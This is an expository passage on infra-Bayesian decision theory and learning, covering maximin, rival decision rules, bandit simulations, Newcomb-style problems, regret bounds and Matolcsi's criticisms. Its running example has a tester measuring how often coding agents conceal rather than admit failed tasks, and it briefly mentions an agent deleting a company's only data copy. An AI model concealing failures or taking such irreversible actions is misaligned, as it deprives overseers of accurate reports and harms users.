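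To test A against B, the gambler can multiply its money by 0.7/0.9 after each disclosure and by 0.3/0.1 after each concealment. If the disclosure rate is exactly 0.9, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. Three concealments in a row turn $1 into $27, which is enough to reject A at the 5 percent level. The Robust Universal Estimator needed eight, because its bets are more cautious and it has to keep one forecast for all the claims. The gambler can't make such a bet against S on disclosure, because S allows either outcome to be certain, so any bet that gains from one of them would have an expected profit under some distribution in S.

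A tester with 100 claims can test each one separately and reject a claim only when the gambler against it reaches $2,000. The chance of ever rejecting at least one true claim is then at most 5 percent. The tester learns which claims to discard but doesn't get a probability for the agent's next reply. The Robust Universal Estimator is worth its extra computation when the tester needs that probability and the claims are ranges that overlap or leave some outcomes open.

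## Choosing an action when a claim leaves outcomes open

A betting market can turn partial claims into a single forecast, but the forecast means little where no claim applies. An infra-Bayesian agent works from the sets themselves, using the maximin rule. Given a credal set C, it chooses the policy π that maximizes

min over μ in C of the expected payoff of π under μ.

If the agent has several partial hypotheses with prior weights, it takes the minimum within each set and averages the minima using the weights. Kosoy explained on AXRP that taking the minimum over a weighted mixture of the sets gives the same result.

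### The predictor's bets

Gelb argues for this rule in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* with a game against Omega, an imaginary opponent who is very good at predicting people. Omega chooses which of two yes-no questions to ask. For each question, the probability that the answer is yes is 1/2. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

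Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet can't affect the answer. Whichever question Omega asks, his probabilities for yes and no add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. Betting on that answer has an expected payoff of at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so he always finds a bet worth taking. Suppose he would say yes to both questions. He is right about both with probability 1/4. The rest of the time, Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His real expected payoff per round is

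0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has the same probabilities for the answers but leaves open how Omega chooses between the questions. Her set of distributions therefore includes the one under which Bob loses, and betting on both questions has a lower expectation of −0.475. Betting on only one has a slightly worse lower expectation of −0.5, because Omega could ask that question exactly when she would be wrong. Ingrid declines to bet, since that guarantees 0.

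Gelb calls the game a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair but together guarantee a loss. This slightly overstates the problem, because Bob wins a quarter of the rounds and is certain to lose only in the long run. He also faces an opponent who knows more than he does. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no finite collection of bets that an agent strictly prefers to not betting can produce a sure loss. Their proof covers maximin and two rival decision rules, and an ordinary Bayesian is the special case with one distribution. Bob's probabilities are coherent by that standard, but his distribution ignores the fact that Omega's question depends on how he will answer.

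A Bayesian who takes the dependence into account can avoid losing money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) analyzes a very similar game. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. A box the buyer takes therefore contains money with probability 1/4, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average. Evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the world, recommends buying nothing. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can bring about. Because the boxes are already filled and at least one contains money, a causal reasoner must give some box at least an even chance of holding $3. The causal reasoner therefore expects to gain at least 50 cents from that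 box and buys it.

The same reasoning works in Gelb's game, and a Bayesian can apply it without simulating Omega. Suppose he gives probability w to Omega being an exploitative predictor, and otherwise expects random questions. If he treats his own bet as evidence, the expected value of betting is 0.05 × (1 − w) − 0.475 × w, which is negative once w exceeds about 9.5 percent. A cruder Bayesian could ignore how the game works and just track how often his bets win. He needs to win 47.6 percent of the time to break even. If he starts by treating all win rates as equally likely, a single loss lowers his estimate to 1/3 and he stops betting.

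Gelb anticipates this escape and notes that it requires the Bayesian to give up the assumption that a bet doesn't influence the answer. The crude learner in effect believes that whichever answer it gives will probably be wrong, although the question already has an answer. Evidential reasoners can defend such beliefs, but Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that their theory fails in other problems involving predictors. A learner also has to lose money before it learns, and an opponent who can predict it could let it win until the stakes rise. Ingrid, by contrast, forgoes an average of five cents every round if Omega actually picks the questions at random.

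The result also depends on whether the players can randomize. If Ingrid can toss a coin that Omega can't predict, and bets on whatever it shows, she is right half the time whichever question Omega asks. That guarantees her an expected payoff of 0.05, which is better than 0, so under the maximin rule she now bets. Bob would profit from the coin too, but he has no reason to use it, because by his own probabilities it is never better than the answer he already favors. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same point about causal reasoners, and doubt that people are very good at being unpredictable. They cite an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

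So the game is a good argument against using a single distribution that ignores one's own policy. It is a weaker argument against Bayesian reasoning in general, because a modest suspicion of Omega is enough to avoid the loss.

### Other rules for the same sets

Maximin is only one of several rules that decision theorists have proposed for choosing with a credal set. In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) compares some of them using a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 percent. Four of his options are enough to show how the rules differ. The last column gives each option's maximum regret, which is the most its expected payoff can fall below the best option's at any chance of heads in that range.

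| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| Tails ticket | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
| Hedged ticket | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| Fixed sum | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |

The maximin rule chooses the fixed sum. E-admissibility, which Levi championed, permits any option that has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set. The tails ticket is best if the chance of heads is below 40 percent, the heads ticket is best if it is above two thirds, and the hedged ticket is best in between. The fixed sum is never best, so E-admissibility rules it out. In a starker example from Schervish and colleagues, the options are two tickets that pay 1 on opposite outcomes and a fixed sum of 0.4, and each outcome has a probability between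 0.25 and 0.75. Maximin chooses the 0.4, even though one of the tickets has an expected payoff of at least 0.5 whatever the probabilities are.

Randomizing removes this conflict as well. Troffaes notes that an agent who takes the tails ticket with probability 20 percent and the hedged ticket with probability 80 percent has an expected payoff of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands, more than the fixed sum. A theorem of Walley's implies that if an agent can randomize freely and its credal set is closed, any maximin choice is also best under some distribution in the set.

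Troffaes observes, in favor of E-admissibility, that it leaves fewer options as beliefs become more precise, whereas maximin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance. He and the survey *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) also cite Seidenfeld's argument that E-admissibility is better for decisions made in stages. The infra-Bayesian update at least keeps a maximin agent from abandoning its best plan partway through. The drawback of E-admissibility is that it often leaves more than one option, as it does here with three of the four, so an agent that has to act needs a further rule. Levi's own theory adds one, such as a test of how secure each option is.

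Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is again the fixed sum, whose largest regret is 0.53, while the next smallest is 0.60. The rule has an advantage over maximin, because a possibility in which every option does equally badly adds no regret and so doesn't affect the choice. But the choice can depend on options the agent would never take. If the tails ticket is withdrawn, the largest regret falls to 0.10 for the hedged ticket and 0.45 for the fixed sum, so the agent switches to the hedged ticket.

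The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another rule in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he meant it for situations where evidence is very sparse. The rule scores each option by t times its lower expectation plus (1 − t) times its upper expectation. A t of 1 gives the maximin rule, and a t of 0 gives pure optimism. In the example, the rule picks the fixed sum if t is above 5/6, the hedged ticket if t is between 1/7 and 5/6, and the tails ticket if t is below 1/7. This avoids a built-in bias toward pessimism, but someone has to choose t, and nothing about the coin helps them choose it.

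### Kosoy's case for maximin

Kosoy defends maximin mainly by arguing that it can reproduce the choices of many rival rules if one changes the hypotheses. To reproduce the Hurwicz rule's choice, one finds the option the rule selects and the distribution under which that option does best, then mixes this distribution into every member of the set with weight 1 − t. When t is 1/2, the rule selects the hedged ticket, which does best when the chance of heads is 70 percent. Mixing changes the range from 28 to 70 percent into 49 to 70 percent. On the new range, the hedged ticket's lower expectation is 2.49, and maximin chooses it.

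Minimax regret can be handled in a similar way. An a-measure contains a constant as well as a distribution, and the constant can be made larger for distributions under which the best available option does worse. In the coin example, if the constant is 3 minus the best expected payoff, each option's lower value is 3 minus its largest regret. That gives 2.47 for the fixed sum and 2.40 for the hedged ticket, so maximin now ranks options by their largest regret. A requirement that the agent do at least as well as some existing policy can also be expressed in this form.

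These reductions show that a designer who adopts maximin gives up less than it seems, but not that the worst case is the right thing to care about. This is because the designer now makes the substantive decisions when choosing the set, and the altered sets depend on the payoffs. Kosoy accepts that such a general framework places few constraints on an agent by itself, and regards it as a language for stating what one wants from the agent.

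A second reason concerns learning. Kosoy calls a class of hypotheses learnable under a decision rule if a single policy eventually scores about as well, by that rule, as the best policy for whichever hypothesis in the class applies. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule both allow learning for a broad class of environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was. Rules that never give a larger set a lower score also allow it, but using them amounts to assuming that open outcomes will turn out in the agent's favor. A rule that adds together the maximin scores for two different payoffs generally doesn't allow learning. Kosoy has posed the question of whether any other rules do as an open problem. If none do, that would be a new kind of argument for maximin.

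In a zero-sum game, the agent is right to assume the worst case because the opponent gains whatever the agent loses. Kosoy said on AXRP that it is trivial to show that an infra-Bayesian agent plays such games optimally.

### Does planning for the worst lead to paralysis?

An obvious objection is that the worst case is usually absurd. For example, a person might have a stroke in the next few seconds whatever they do, but nobody should choose a career on that basis. An agent that judged its options by this possibility would see no difference between them, or would always choose to say goodbye to people.

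The reply is that an infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and uses its prior to weigh the hypotheses against each other. One hypothesis can put a low upper bound on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn to rely on it.

Suppose an agent can play a slot machine with an average payoff of 0.6, play a second machine with an average payoff of 0.5, or phone home, which is worth 0.3. An ordinary hypothesis with weight 0.95 assigns these values. Another hypothesis, with weight 0.05, leaves open whether a meteor will strike tonight and make all winnings worthless, although the call would still be worth 0.3. The first machine then scores 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.57, the second scores 0.475, and the call scores 0.3, so the agent plays the first machine. If the meteor made the call worthless too, the meteor hypothesis would give every option the same score,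 so it would not affect the choice.

This reply depends on the weights. If the agent pools both hypotheses into one set without weights, the machines score 0 and the agent phones home. Even with weights, it phones home if the ordinary hypothesis has a weight below 1/2. So the agent avoids paralysis only if somebody has written down an informative hypothesis and given it enough weight.

The objection still applies where the agent has no relevant claim. If none of the agent's hypotheses constrains the payouts of a third slot machine, that machine's lower expectation is 0 under all of them, so the agent prefers any machine that guarantees an average of even 0.01. Trying the third machine wouldn't help, because however often it paid out, the sets would still contain a distribution under which it never pays again.

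Philosophers call a related problem belief inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* considers two rival hypotheses when the probability of the first could be anything from 0 to 1. Conditioning every distribution on some evidence leaves the range at 0 to 1, because a prior of 0 stays at 0, a prior of 1 stays at 1, and the values in between still fill the gap. Walley accepted this and thought that people who claim complete ignorance should expect no useful conclusions. But if the range starts slightly narrower, at 0.01 to 0.99, and the evidence is 1,000 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, the new range runs from 0.91 to almost 1.

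For the third machine, the designer can add hypotheses such as "it pays at least 0.2 on average" and give them some weight, but only if the designer knows that the machine exists. Unexpected opportunities pose the same problem. Suppose no claim covers whether it will rain tomorrow, and someone offers the agent a bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent refuses because the worst case is a loss of $10. It then refuses the opposite bet for the same reason. Accepting both would have earned $5 whatever the weather. An agent that expected both offers would have compared plans covering the two bets together and accepted both.

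Unforeseen dangers are also a problem, because the agent's worst case is only the worst that its hypotheses allow. If none of those hypotheses is true, the real outcome can be worse than the lower expectation.

### Bandit experiments

Aryal and colleagues tested the rule in simulations of bandits, which are problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or arms. Their program stores a finite list of a-measures and, for each arm, counts of pulls and rewards. At every step, it calculates the expected payoff of each policy on a list of candidates, some of which may randomize, under every a-measure and keeps the lowest figure for each policy. It then follows the policy with the highest of these figures and updates the a-measures on the result.

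In the earlier interval bandit example, two machines have shifting chances, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. An agent certain that the first machine is better always plays it, and can fall short of the better machine by as much as 0.5 per round, which happens when the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent never falls short by more than 0.3 per round.

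Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed combinations would also choose the second arm. They correctly note that the intervals alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use, but the obvious prior gives the same answer here. The experiment shows that the program carries out the maximin calculation correctly, but it involves no learning.

The trap bandit is a harder test. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, neither arm is a trap, and choosing the worse arm yields 0.4 less per pull on average. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often is also a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The reported regrets imply that this happens on 1 percent of that arm's pulls, so pulling it yields 9.6 less on average than pulling the other arm. The infra-Bayesian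 agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more often, but Knightian uncertainty over whether the world is safe or risky.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
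| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Its median regret was 9.6, equivalent to a single pull of the trapped arm, while the median for the Bayesian with the wrong prior was equivalent to more than 60 pulls. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true, barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

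The largest regrets in the results fit runs of 100 rounds, and 100 pulls of the trapped arm would lead to at least one catastrophe 63 percent of the time. This suggests that the misinformed Bayesian kept pulling the arm until a catastrophe occurred. A single loss of 1,000 proves that the world is risky, but the agent learns this only after taking the loss. Its prior didn't have to be very accurate to prevent this. Once an agent knows which arm usually has the higher reward, that arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10r, where r is the probability of a risky world. This is less than 0.3 whenever r is above 4 percent, so a Bayesian who began with a probability of 10 percent would have been cautious too.

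In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, which corresponds to choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The Bayesian typically chose it once. This result illustrates the paralysis objection. The usual reply requires weights on the safe and risky worlds, which this agent doesn't have. If it did, it would be an ordinary Bayesian, because its uncertainty about everything else is already expressed as a prior.

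Such small problems help check that a program does what the theory requires, and they help measure how much reward is lost through caution when the right answer is known. They can't establish that worst-case planning is better in general, because the experimenters decide how often the trap is real. The trap bandit also doesn't test non-realizability, the problem that motivated infra-Bayesianism, because both agents' hypotheses included every world in it. The misinformed Bayesian had a bad prior, but it wasn't missing a hypothesis. A test of non-realizability would need an environment that neither agent can fully describe. Even a program limited to small hypothesis spaces could be tested this way if the environment were complicated enough.

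### Environments that react to the agent's policy

Omega's game is one of many in which the outcome depends on what others expect the agent to do. The best known is Newcomb's problem. In the version that Aryal and colleagues simulated, the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because that always yields $1 more than the opaque box alone. But if the predictor is reliable, agents that take both boxes get $1, while those that take only the opaque box get $10.

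The program evaluates whole policies and calculates the chance of each prediction from the policy it is evaluating. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, and taking both is worth 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2. The two are worth the same when the predictor is right 55 percent of the time. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, which is the best policy in each case.

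The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The predictor was fully specified, which left nothing open, so the worst case played no part. Any agent that evaluated policies with this formula would have made the same choices. The maximin rule alone doesn't lead to taking one box. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a version of causal decision theory that considers several distributions and plans for the worst. An agent following it refuses to buy from their seller but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

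For an agent that doesn't start with such a formula, Kosoy described a more general method on AXRP. Under the hypothesis, the predictor can predict anything, but the agent receives an infinite payoff if a prediction turns out to be false. The agent will never observe anything that contradicts this, because a perfect predictor is never wrong. If the agent plans to take one box, it gets $10 if the predictor foresaw this and an infinite payoff if not, so the worst case is $10. By the same reasoning, the worst case for taking both boxes is $1, so the agent takes one. Kosoy and Appel later found a less artificial way to write this, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions. The empty set represents an impossible event, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

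The method fails if a wrong prediction can prevent its own test. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects that an agent who sees it full will leave the first box behind. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty. The agent then never sees the second box full and can't prove the prediction wrong, so the infinite payoff never arrives and the empty box remains a possible worst case. Kosoy and Appel exclude such problems with a condition they call pseudocausality, which requires that outcomes not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising.

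## How well a learner with partial hypotheses is guaranteed to do

An infra-Bayesian agent can plan for the worst case in a given set of probability distributions. If it starts with several partial hypotheses, it also has to learn which of them it can rely on, and it loses some payoff while it learns. Theorists measure this loss as regret, which is how far a learner's payoff falls short of a stated benchmark.

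### The benchmark

Suppose a tester has two coding agents, X and Y. In each round the tester gives one of them an impossible task, and scores 1 point if the agent admits that it failed and 0 if it doesn't. The tester is considering two claims:

- X admits failure with probability at least 0.7, whatever came before.
- Y admits failure with probability at least 0.9, whatever came before.

Each claim leaves the other agent's behavior open. If the claim about X is true, the tester can guarantee an average of 0.7 points by always choosing X. This is the claim's maximin value, the highest lower expectation of any action. The claim about Y has a maximin value of 0.9. Appel and Kosoy define a learner's regret under a hypothesis M over T rounds as

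T × (maximin value of M) − (expected total payoff),

where the expected payoff comes from whichever environment consistent with M is worst for that learner.

Over 1,000 rounds, a learner with low regret under both claims can expect at least about 700 points if only the claim about X is true. If the claim about Y is true, it can expect at least about 900, whether or not the claim about X is also true. So the guarantee comes from the true claim with the highest maximin value. That value depends on the payoffs as well as on how precise the claim is. For example, a very precise claim about the language of the replies would add nothing here.

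If both claims are false, the only true hypothesis left is the set of all distributions. It allows both agents to conceal everything, so its maximin value is 0. Every learner then has no regret, even one that always picks the less candid agent, and the guarantee is empty. (It wouldn't be empty if the tester could check the work by hand for a certain 0.6 points, because even the set of all distributions guarantees that.)

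A learner can also get a weaker guarantee from two true claims than from their combination. Claim A, about disclosing failures, and claim S, about replying in English, together imply that a disclosure in English has probability at least 0.85. Suppose the tester scores only for disclosures in English. Each claim alone allows these to have probability 0, so a learner with A and S on its list, but not their intersection, has no useful guarantee even if both are true. The designer can add intersections to the list, but 20 claims produce about a million sets, so the Robust Universal Estimator would have to process roughly 50,000 times as many.

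Work on adversarial bandits usually applies a stricter benchmark, the total that the best single arm would have earned in the same rounds. If X admits every failure, a learner that scores 700 in 1,000 rounds has no regret under the claim about X but is 300 points behind the best arm in hindsight. In a bandit, the hindsight benchmark can't be lower than the maximin one, because a true lower bound on an arm's expected payoff holds in every round. Kosoy and Pathak describe competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis as the easier task. A designer can narrow the gap by adding claims that X admits failure with probability at least 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. If X always admits failure, all of these claims are true, and a learner with low regret has to score about 990.

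With only a few arms, a learner doesn't need partial hypotheses to get this kind of guarantee. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) cites a bound on hindsight regret of order √(kT) for k arms over T rounds, which requires no knowledge of how the arms behave. But with a million arms, the bound per round falls to 0.1 points only after about 100 million rounds. A hypothesis that connects the arms lets the learner draw conclusions about arms it has never tried.

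Hindsight regret can be unavoidably large when each round is an episode with many steps. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem about a family of such problems in which it must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. This could happen if an opponent secretly picks a sequence of 20 yes-or-no moves and, in every episode, gives 1 point only if the learner plays exactly that sequence. One plan would have won every episode, but there are over a million plans, and each failure rules out only one. The maximin value is 0 because the opponent could have given no points, so a learner that never finds the sequence has no regret relative to that value.

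The hindsight benchmark also does not account for how the environment reacts to the learner's choices. It scores an arm by the reward that arm would have given in each round after the history that actually occurred, even if the environment would have responded quite differently to a learner who had always chosen that arm.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some learner's regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^p under every hypothesis in the class, for some p below 1. The regret per round then shrinks toward zero. With p = 1/2, a hundred times as many rounds reduces the bound on regret per round to a tenth.

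Some problems aren't learnable, with or without credal sets. Suppose an agent's first move is left or right. In one environment, left leads to a payoff of 1 in every later round, and right leads to 0 forever. The other environment reverses these payoffs. Over T rounds, a learner that goes left with probability q has a regret of (1 − q)T in the first environment and qT in the second, so its regret is at least T/2 in one of them. Later observations can't reduce this regret, because the first move determines every later payoff. An action with permanent consequences like these is called a trap.

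Credal sets can eliminate regret without making the agent safer. If the designer merges the two environments into one credal set, the agent's best policy is to toss a coin, which guarantees T/2 on average. The agent then has no regret under the merged hypothesis but still has an even chance of getting nothing.

The existing theorems therefore exclude traps. One way is to divide time into episodes with a fresh start after each, as when a tester resets a sandbox between sessions. Another is to require that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever nature does within the limits of the hypothesis. Kosoy has proved that partial hypotheses with finitely many states are learnable under the second condition, even if the agent can't observe the state directly. A coding agent that can delete a company's only copy of its data meets neither condition. The trap in Aryal and colleagues'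 2026 simulations was milder, because the agent could carry on playing afterward. Infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to solve the problem of traps, which Kosoy regards as separate from non-realizability.

### Bandits whose arms have credal sets

Learnability by itself says little about how long learning takes. Kosoy's 2024 work, a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives numerical bounds for bandits with partial hypotheses. It builds on UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", a standard algorithm for ordinary bandits. With payoffs between −1 and 1, UCB gives an arm that has averaged m over t pulls the score

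m + 2√(ln T / t),

and plays the arm with the highest score. The second term is largest for arms that the learner has seldom tried. If the optimistic score is accurate, the learner is playing the best arm. If it is too high, the new result will tend to lower it, and this can't happen very often. UCB's regret is at most 8√(kT ln T) + 3k, which for ten arms and a million rounds is about 0.094 per round. No algorithm can guarantee a regret below √(kT)/10 in every environment.

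In Kosoy's version, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and an outcome can include information beyond the payoff. The problem amounts to a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses an arm and nature chooses a distribution from that arm's set. Kosoy measures regret relative to the value of this game.

The hypotheses take the form of linear equations. For example, a tester might think that an agent discloses a fixed fraction of its failures, but have no idea how often it will fail. The condition is then

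u × P(disclosed failure) = v × P(failure),

where v/u is the unknown fraction. The distributions that satisfy this equation form a convex set, and the learner has to find out the two numbers u and v. In general, a hypothesis consists of Z unknown numbers and imposes W equations on each arm. Kosoy's algorithm, called IUCB, has a regret of order

Z² × (1/sine + 1) × R × √(WT),

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of arms doesn't appear in this formula, and neither does the number of outcomes.

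The other two quantities, the sine and R, have no counterpart in the theory of ordinary linear bandits. The sine is taken of the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the space of distributions, where some outcome has probability zero. If the angle is shallow, a small error in the learned numbers moves the meeting point a long way, just as slightly tilting one of two nearly parallel lines moves the point where they cross. R is a generalized condition number, which measures how much a calculation magnifies errors in its inputs. Either quantity can make the bound too large to be useful. Kosoy also proved lower bounds for special cases to examine how regret depends on the dimension, the angle and R.

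### Earning points and gathering information

In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended these results to partial hypotheses that needn't be linear. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. It measures how hard it is for a learner to earn a good payoff while gathering useful information.

Suppose the learner has a forecast F of what each action will lead to, and draws its next action from a probability distribution p. For each hypothesis M, calculate

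(maximin value of M) − (expected payoff of p under F) − γ × (expected squared distance from F to M).

The first two terms give the regret under M if the forecast is right about payoffs. The third gives credit for information, because if M disagrees with the forecast about actions the learner is likely to take, the learner will soon see from the outcomes which is more accurate. This term uses the same Hellinger distance as the Robust Universal Estimator, so it is zero for a hypothesis that allows the forecast. The number γ sets how much regret a given amount of information offsets. The learner chooses p to minimize the largest result over all hypotheses, and the decision-estimation coefficient is that minimum.

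In the example with agents X and Y, suppose the forecast probability of an admission is 0.7 for X and 0.5 for Y. The claim about X agrees with this forecast. The claim about Y disagrees, and its squared distance is 0.106 in the rounds when the learner picks Y. If the learner picks Y with probability q, its expected payoff under the forecast is 0.7 − 0.2q. The expression above is then:

- 0.2q for the claim about X;
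- 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.106γq for the claim about Y.

If the learner never picks Y, it never learns whether the claim about Y is true, and it misses out on 0.2 points per round if it is. If it picks Y often, it wastes points when the claim is false. The best compromise is to set q to about 1.9/γ, which makes the two expressions equal.

Appel and Kosoy use the coefficient in their version of an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions. Each round has four steps:

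1. A forecaster, such as the Robust Universal Estimator, predicts the outcome of every action.
2. The learner calculates the best p for this forecast and draws an action from it.
3. The learner observes the outcome and passes it to the forecaster.
4. The learner drops any hypothesis whose squared distances from the forecasts add up to more than β, the forecaster's error bound.

To avoid picking γ by hand, they replace the coefficient with zero if it is negative, add γε², where ε² = β/T, and choose the γ that minimizes the sum. With two claims and a 1 percent chance that the error bound fails, β is about 6. For 10,000 rounds, γ is then about 25 in the example, and the learner picks Y 7.5 percent of the time. If Y really conceals half of its failures and the forecast stays at 0.5, the learner drops the claim about Y after about 750 rounds, in which it tries Y about 57 times. It loses about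 11 points in this test compared with always choosing X.

The regret of this algorithm is at most

2T × (minimized sum) + α + 2Tδ,

where α is the forecaster's bound on the total overestimate of payoffs, δ is the probability that a bound fails, and the minimized sum is for the least favorable forecast. This leads to a condition for learnability. A problem is learnable if the minimized sum shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and a forecaster exists whose errors grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If the sum shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, the problem isn't learnable. The rate of shrinkage also limits how fast regret grows, leaving aside the difficulty of forecasting:

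| Minimized sum shrinks like | Upper bound on regret grows like | Lower bound on regret grows like |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | theorem doesn't apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The upper and lower bounds don't match. In the middle row, regret over 10,000 rounds could be anywhere from about 100 to about 1,000 points, ignoring constants. The lower bound for ordinary hypotheses is considerably tighter. Appel and Kosoy's bounds separate learnable problems from unlearnable ones when accurate forecasting is possible, but they often leave the speed of learning uncertain.

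### What the 2025 theory improves

For the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis, Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension from Z² to Z and left the rest of the formula unchanged. With ten unknown numbers, the new bound is ten times smaller. Because the bound on regret per round is proportional to 1/√T, guaranteeing a given regret per round takes about 100 times fewer rounds. For ordinary linear bandits, the best achievable regret is also proportional to the dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

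Their other application is to robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent moves between states and each action has a credal set of possible results. The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Earlier work had a bound that grew as T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy's bound grows as T^(1/2):

H × √(S³AT),

again apart from logarithmic factors. It assumes that nature always has some permitted way to keep the expected payoff for the rest of an episode to 1 or less.

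The new bound is better only when the number of episodes, T, is large enough. If both bounds use the same payoff scale and we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, T must exceed S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes with ten states (S) and four actions (A).

In the proof, Appel and Kosoy replace each hypothesis with a much vaguer one about a single recommended action in each state at each step. At a road junction, for example, the vaguer hypothesis might be that if the agent turns left, its immediate payoff plus a value assigned to the place it reaches will average at least 0.6. It leaves the results of all other actions open. The vaguer hypothesis is true whenever the original is, and low regret under it implies low regret under the original, so the learner can ignore every action except the recommended ones.

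Appel and Kosoy's algorithms aren't computationally efficient. In the decision process, the learner chooses a plan for a whole episode in each round. With ten steps, ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ plans (more than 10⁶⁰), even without randomization. Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could have regret proportional to √T. Such an algorithm exists for two-player zero-sum games in which the learner sees the opponent's moves, but when the opponent represents nature, the learner sees only the results.

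In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak made progress on computation with their polynomial-time learner for one family of linear hypotheses. They also relate their setting to smoothed adversaries, which online learning theorists use to make worst cases less extreme. A smoothed adversary can't give any event more than a fixed multiple of its probability under some reference distribution. If the reference distribution makes 1,000 inputs equally likely and the multiple is ten, no input can have a probability above 1 percent. The permitted distributions form a credal set, so the smoothed adversary is a special case of Kosoy and Pathak's adversary. But their learner has to discover the credal set, which the learner in smoothed online learning knows in advance.

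### Matolcsi's criticisms

LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index lists two posts by David Matolcsi. He published both on February 28, 2023, after studying the subject for three months under Kosoy's mentorship. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* examines how much low regret guarantees about an agent's behavior. *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* assesses the whole research program.

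In a simplified version of an example from the post on guarantees, an agent can keep or waste 1 point in each round. It also loses 10 points whenever the next bit is 1. Its actions don't affect the bits, so it should never waste a point. Suppose the agent wastes a point in every round for as long as the bits alternate between 0 and 1, and stops for good when the pattern breaks. If its hypotheses are all coins with a fixed bias, it has low regret under each of them, because under each one the pattern soon breaks. With a fair coin, it wastes about two points in total. If the bits actually alternate forever, it wastes a point in every round.

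A partial hypothesis that leaves the bits unspecified doesn't prevent this. In its worst case, every bit is a 1 and the agent loses 10 points per round. With alternating bits, the agent loses 5 points per round on average, and the bad habit raises that to 6. The agent still does better than its benchmark, so it has no regret.

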